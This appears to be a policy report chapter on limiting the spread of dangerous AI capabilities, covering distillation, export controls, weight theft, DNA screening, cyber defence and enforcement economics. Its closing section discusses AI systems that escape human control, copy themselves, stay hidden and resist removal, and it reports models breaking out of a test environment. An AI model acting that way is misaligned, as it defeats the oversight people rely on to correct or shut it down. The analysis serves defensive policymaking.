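American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, so they also depend on compute being scarce. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls by giving Chinese laboratories another way to catch up, but that this is a reason to keep them. In its view, Chinese progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, and observers who don't know this take the progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic also says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so limiting chips would limit both distillation and ordinary training.

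CNAS also supports action against distillation, but it notes that the teacher model runs on American servers, which suggests that distillation requires fewer chips of the developer's own. It adds that once one Chinese developer has gained capabilities this way, others can distil its model without using an American one.

In the worked example, training the student on 100 billion tokens of answers takes about 13,500 H100-hours at half of peak speed, or less than a day on a thousand chips. Generating the answers takes the equivalent of 280,000 H100-hours, all on the American side. Chip controls would therefore hardly affect extraction. They would affect the student's pre-training, which takes about two million H100-hours, and any large-scale reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic is right that a complete copying programme needs many chips, but it overstates how many extraction requires.

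Chip prices suggest how far distillation offsets export controls. Nvidia's export-compliant H20 gives a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. If distillation cuts the compute a copier needs to a third, a copier using H20s pays about what it would have paid using H100s without distillation. This supports the complaint that distillation undercuts the controls, but it is also a reason to keep them, since a copier that could use both H100s and distillation would pay only a third as much. The comparison leaves out smuggled chips, foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and limits on how many chips a company can get at any price.

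The controls can therefore at best delay a developer that is trying to reach a fixed level of capability. Heim and Pilz consider this a reasonable use of them, particularly for abilities that are hard to defend against. The controls do more against a laboratory that wants to surpass the frontier models it learned from, because it can't copy answers from a model that nobody has built. It has to find new methods and run very large training jobs of its own. Compute at this level is still concentrated, and *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

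The American government has also tried controlling models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. An order like this stops distillation, because nobody can query a disabled model, but businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

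### What secure weights still protect

American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, through cybersecurity and programmes to catch disloyal staff. CNAS points out that distillation gets around these defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. The defences are still useful, because stealing the weights gives someone much more than distillation does.

In the worked example, the distiller must still use 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train its own base model, and the resulting student lacks some of the teacher's abilities. A thief avoids all 2 × 10²⁶ operations and gets every ability. Theft also weakens export controls more, because the thief needs chips only to run the model. The company sees no suspicious requests, and the thief can later remove the model's refusals or use its full probabilities to train other students.

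How long this protection lasts depends on the kind of attack. Once an open-weight model gives equally good help with a particular kind, an attacker has little reason to steal a closed one. Until then, the protection holds only if every developer with the same capability keeps its weights safe. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 54% with fifteen.

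Security matters most for models that outsiders can't yet use. A distiller can't query a model before its release, so stealing the weights is the quickest way to copy one that a company keeps for its own researchers. SB 53 requires the plans that large developers publish to explain how they secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

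## What protection remains when many actors have the capability?

Secure weights, compute thresholds and usage monitoring all limit who gets a capability. Once many actors have it, protection depends on other things, such as whether an attacker can get the necessary laboratory supplies or how quickly a hospital repairs its software. Researchers disagree about how far governments should rely on those defences and how hard they should still try to limit the number of capable actors.

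### How controls wear out

In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) explains how controls on a dangerous capability can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. The government tolerates access for some of them and has to keep out the rest, and its controls fail if keeping them out takes more effort than it can sustain.

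A small example shows the mechanism, with formulas and numbers that are illustrative and not Sytsma's own. Let vᵢ be the value of the capability to actor i, C(t) its cost after t years, and N(t) the number of actors for whom vᵢ is greater than C(t). If the government tolerates A actors and spends e a year on keeping out each of the others, its yearly burden is:

B(t) = e × (N(t) − A)

Suppose the cost starts at $100 million and falls each year to a quarter of its previous level, while the number of interested actors starts at five and doubles each year. The government tolerates five actors and spends $2 million a year on each of the others, from a yearly budget of $100 million.

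| Year | Cost of the capability | Interested actors | Actors to keep out | Burden at $2 million each | Burden if it grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | 10 | 5 | $10 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 20 | 15 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 40 | 35 | $70 million | $46 million |
| 4 | $390,000 | 80 | 75 | $150 million | $67 million |
| 5 | $98,000 | 160 | 155 | $310 million | $96 million |
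| 6 | $24,000 | 320 | 315 | $630 million | $137 million |

At $2 million per actor, the controls fail in the fourth year. In the last column, where the burden grows with the square root of the number of actors to keep out, the controls last until the sixth year.

The difference between the two columns depends on the method of enforcement. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers who illegally sell China access to American models. Pursuing them one at a time costs the government more with every new reseller. Requiring a few large cloud companies to check their customers should cost it less for each extra actor, at least while most buyers still need those companies.

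Export controls and rules on cloud access make the capability more expensive to acquire. In the example, quadrupling its cost delays every row by one year, and a sixteenfold increase delays them by two. Sytsma notes that such tools mainly affect actors who value the capability at close to its price. A state that values it at $500 million will pay either $25 million or $100 million, but a criminal group that values it at $50 million will pay only the lower price. A year later, the higher price will have fallen to $25 million, and the group will be able to afford it.

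Sytsma concludes that controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The example has its own three conditions: the cost keeps falling, the interested actors outnumber those the government tolerates, and the burden outgrows the budget. One government can do little about the first, because chips and algorithms improve worldwide. It can ease the second by tolerating more users or by making the capability less valuable to people who would misuse it, and the third by choosing enforcement that scales well. If the budget grew 50% a year, the burden in the last column would never overtake it, because that burden eventually grows about 41% a year.

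But counting actors can make controls look more successful than they are. A government that keeps the capability from 74 of 75 actors has done well by this measure, but the one it missed may be the terrorist group it was worried about. Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to build defences at later steps between having a model and causing harm, especially around inputs that stay scarce after the models have spread.

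### The dispute over nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's case for nonproliferation is strongest where one successful attack would be a catastrophe. As Toner describes the usual argument, AI could make it much easier to release a new bioweapon or disable critical infrastructure, some groups would certainly try, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner disputes only the conclusion that the danger can't be managed without preventing widespread access.

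Unlike other defences, restricting access also works against attacks nobody has foreseen. A government can stockpile masks for a pandemic, but it can't prepare in the same way for a weapon it hasn't thought of.

Toner would use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, for large defensive projects. Delaying the spread lengthens the buffer, and Toner supports limited efforts to do so, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private. Forecasting the capability earlier also lengthens it. If a defence takes 18 months to build and copies appear six months after the original, a forecast made a year before the original appears gives defenders enough time without restricting anyone's access.

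In April 2025, Toner thought that defenders' time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. Defenders who started preparing then have now had about 20 months.

A buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This worry is realistic because GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training alone. Toner is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

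Supporters and critics of nonproliferation disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an exception because they explicitly want to indefinitely prevent misusable models from spreading.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to the measures needed to enforce limits on the spread of AI. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so governments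 serious about stopping its spread would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit even paid access to closed models.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite earlier attempts to control dangerous information, such as American export controls on encryption software. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The precedent applies only in part, because encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that builds attacks can directly harm other people.

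They accept some controls. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They worry most that a government relying on restricted access will neglect its other defences, and that one breakthrough in cheap training would then leave everybody exposed at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments prefer restrictions. Building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act. A president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is a good explanation, but it weakens their case. If American institutions are as bad at this work as they say, the defences may not be ready when the capability spreads, and delaying that spread would be worth more.

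Whether a delay helps depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to hold back an open-weight release when some actors can get an equivalent sooner than others. It assumes that each actor's waiting time is exponential, meaning that an actor still waiting has the same chance of success every month. If the average wait is a months and the developer withholds the model for w months, the average delay is:

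D = a × (1 − e^(−w/a))

If the developer withholds the weights for a year, a state that needs three months on average to find an equivalent loses an average of only 2.9 months. A criminal group that needs a year on average loses 7.6 months, and a small security team that needs three years loses 10.2, so in this example the delay is longest for a defender.

The developer can correct this by giving defenders access through its own servers, provided its filters don't reject their work. Nobody has good figures on how often filters do. The paper calls for records of how often providers refuse defensive requests, how long fixes take to reach users, and what substitutes were available when a developer withheld a model. Without such records, arguments about the net effect of withholding rest largely on assumed numbers like these.

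### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the defences that remain. It follows a capability through five stages: somebody develops it, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety measures act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the last three.

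In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret designs. The company can avoid some attempts by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the designs. It can also prepare a remedy for a successful theft by leaving false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer doesn't know which ones to trust.

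The three kinds of measure multiply. If U is the number of attempted attacks, p the share that succeed and D the average damage, the expected harm is:

H = U × p × D

With 100 attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, the annual harm is $500 million. If cheap copies quadruple the attempts, it rises to $2 billion. Three measures that each halve one of these factors would then cut it to $250 million, less than before the copies appeared, even though none of the measures is especially strong.

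That result assumes that progress on one factor doesn't undo progress on another, and that average damage is the right measure. A low average is not reassuring when a single pandemic could kill millions. One capable model might also help an attacker at every stage: choosing a target, getting past its defences and disrupting its recovery.

To put such measures in place, Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect. American research agencies acted early on software flaws by investing in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. The response to smoking is a less encouraging precedent, because governments took decades to act after people understood the dangers. With a capability lag of months, a response that slow would come long after other developers had copied the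 capability.

### Biology: controlling the inputs

An attacker making a pathogen needs laboratory equipment, materials and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend checking orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to attempt such projects with AI to find gaps. These checks work whichever AI model the attacker used, if any. In the terms of Sytsma's model, they lower the capability's value to an attacker but not to a drug company.

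Several imperfect checks can together give good protection. If an attacker needs three controlled inputs and the check on each one independently catches 70% of illegitimate buyers, only 2.7% get all three. If attackers learn from a model how to disguise their orders and each check then catches 40%, about 22% get all three.

The number of sellers matters too. Suppose each seller of synthetic DNA independently catches 70% of dangerous orders, and a rejected customer can try the next seller without anyone reporting the first attempt. A customer who tries up to five sellers then has an 83% chance of finding one that accepts the order. Screening is therefore also based on an assumption of few actors, since it works best when the sellers are few, known and willing to warn one another.

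These inputs are also harder to police than uranium. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and security, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes arms control easier. Governments still have no working system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon suggests screening people who seek access to advanced tools for making DNA, which would extend controls from DNA orders to the machines that fill them.

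AI may also weaken the remaining obstacles. Kyle Chan warns in the same collection that models could help an attacker find materials and spread a pathogen, a step that would otherwise be a major bottleneck. Qi Haotian adds that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with poorly supervised laboratories, materials that cross borders easily and practical know-how shared online. A country with strict screening is therefore still exposed to the least supervised laboratories abroad.

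If prevention fails, treatment will probably be slow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors in which an AI system releases a virus and friendly AI helps people respond. Designing a vaccine may be quick in that scenario, but clinical trials and production could still take months or years. Giving defenders better models would do little to shorten those steps.

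Measures that work before a vaccine exists are therefore especially valuable. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing vaccines that cover many pathogens. If infections double every week, spotting an outbreak four weeks earlier means responding to a sixteenth as many cases. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth funding even if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

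### Cyberattacks: how fast can defenders repair?

A cyberattacker needs a model, a computer and an internet connection, and the target is often already online, so an attack requires almost nothing that a seller could screen. Bernardi and colleagues expect small groups to fear retaliation less than governments do, so threats of punishment may also work poorly. Most protection therefore has to come from defence and recovery.

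RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that in May 2026 Google described a criminal group preparing a mass attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped to develop the group's attack program. The commentary recommends that Britain clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. That would help the police after an attack, but it wouldn't fix the flaws that make attacks possible.

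The time available for repairs after a staged release depends on the capability lag, but defenders also face a steady stream of new flaws. If attackers learn to exploit λ new flaws a month and each stays open for w months afterwards, the average number open at any time is:

O = λ × w

If ten flaws are discovered each month and each stays open for two months, 20 are open at any time. If cheap models raise discoveries to 50 a month and repairs still take two months, 100 are open. To get back to 20, defenders would have to close each flaw within about 12 days. A cloud company is much more likely to manage that than a hospital with old machines.

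Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful because defenders have faced a similar problem before. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a superhuman scale. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a normal part of software testing. Defenders had a harder time in the early years of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites.

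The comparison is imperfect because those tools mainly find flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Finding a flaw helps both sides, but a working attack helps the attacker more directly. Defenders still have an advantage over time if they remove old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that neither side is bound to win, because the balance differs between tools and depends partly on research and policy. It recommends funding AI research that helps defenders more than attackers.

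Preparing to recover from attacks protects even organisations that can't patch quickly. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, duplicate systems for essential services and practice restarting an electricity grid. These measures limit the damage whichever flaw an attacker used. They take longer to put in place than a software patch takes to write, so starting only once an open model can carry out the attack would be too late.

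### Can the largest developers protect everyone else?

Heim and Pilz give the main argument for why concentration at the frontier still helps. The developers with the most computing power usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they can warn governments and build defensive tools before others catch up. They can also run more copies of a model, or run them faster, so a leading developer may outperform an attacker with an equally capable model.

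As a rough estimate, if defenders search the same software as attackers with ten times as much effort, and each unit of effort is equally likely to find a given flaw next, defenders find the flaw first with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Out of 100 flaws, attackers find about nine first, and one may be enough to break in. Defenders must also repair the other 91 and get the repairs installed before attackers find those flaws too.

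Much of the benefit depends on organisations that have never dealt with a frontier laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient for schools, power grids and small government agencies. The Sidechannel reports that European companies are struggling with the rising cost of AI security tools and the restrictions built into them (*AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’*, 2026). Qi notes that poorer countries may have even less capacity to respond.

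Giving defenders a long head start also costs the leading developers money. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that these developers earn their best margins in the short period before competitors match a model. Every week of restricted access uses up part of that period, and no company will build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. If that is right, very long restrictions would reduce the income that pays for the lead. Governments could relieve some of this financial pressure by paying for defensive access.

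Most leading developers are in two countries, so few people need to relay a warning. Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse models, and that they set up an emergency channel for attacks made to look as if the other country launched them. Shared safety guidelines would discourage "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. The information sharing and emergency channel would still be useful after open-weight models had spread, but the guidelines would do little to stop someone who could download a model and remove its safeguards.

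Superior models help least where attacking is much easier than defending. For such capabilities, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to delay their spread substantially, including tighter control of access to computing power. This partly restores the case for nonproliferation, but only for these capabilities and only if somebody recognises them early.

### Systems that escape human control

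Toner doesn't extend the case for adaptation to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience with new technologies that put dangerous tools in the wrong hands but no experience with machines smarter than people. When people misuse AI, societies can learn from early attacks and improve their defences. They might not get that chance with a system that could outwit the people responding to it.

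Toner is more open to controls aimed at the frontier, such as chip export limits that restrict how many actors have giant computing clusters. Features built into chips might also help the United States and China check that the other is keeping an agreement on advanced AI, though these features need much more technical work.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI. They propose limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval of important decisions, and powers to remove a harmful AI system from its role. These measures are a reasonable response to growing dependence, but they require people to keep enough authority to use them, so they offer little protection against a system that is already resisting removal.

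Cheap copies of older models are a smaller worry if an escaped system has to be the most capable one around to survive, because companies and governments with stronger models might find a weaker system and shut it down. But if a fixed level of ability is enough for a system to copy itself to other machines and stay hidden, every developer that reaches that level creates another chance of escape. If each developer has a 1% chance of an escape per year, the yearly risk is about 5% with five developers and 39% with fifty. Keeping it at 5% with fifty developers would require each to reduce its chance to about 0.1%.

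Some protection might remain if methods of control spread as easily as capabilities do. A leading laboratory could publish a technique that works, and later developers could adopt it without repeating the research, though they would still have to want to use it and pay to do so. A small group is also less likely to notice if its model escapes. OpenAI had its own staff and monitoring when its models broke out of a test environment in July, while somebody training a copy on rented servers may have neither.

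Heim and Pilz also want governments to be ready to delay the spread of inherently uncontrollable models, but falling costs limit how long such a delay could last. If the first dangerous system cost $1 billion to train and the price of matching it fell by three quarters each year, a developer could match it for about $4 million after four years. Controls on giant computing clusters would no longer cover that developer, so researchers would have roughly four years to learn how to control such systems.
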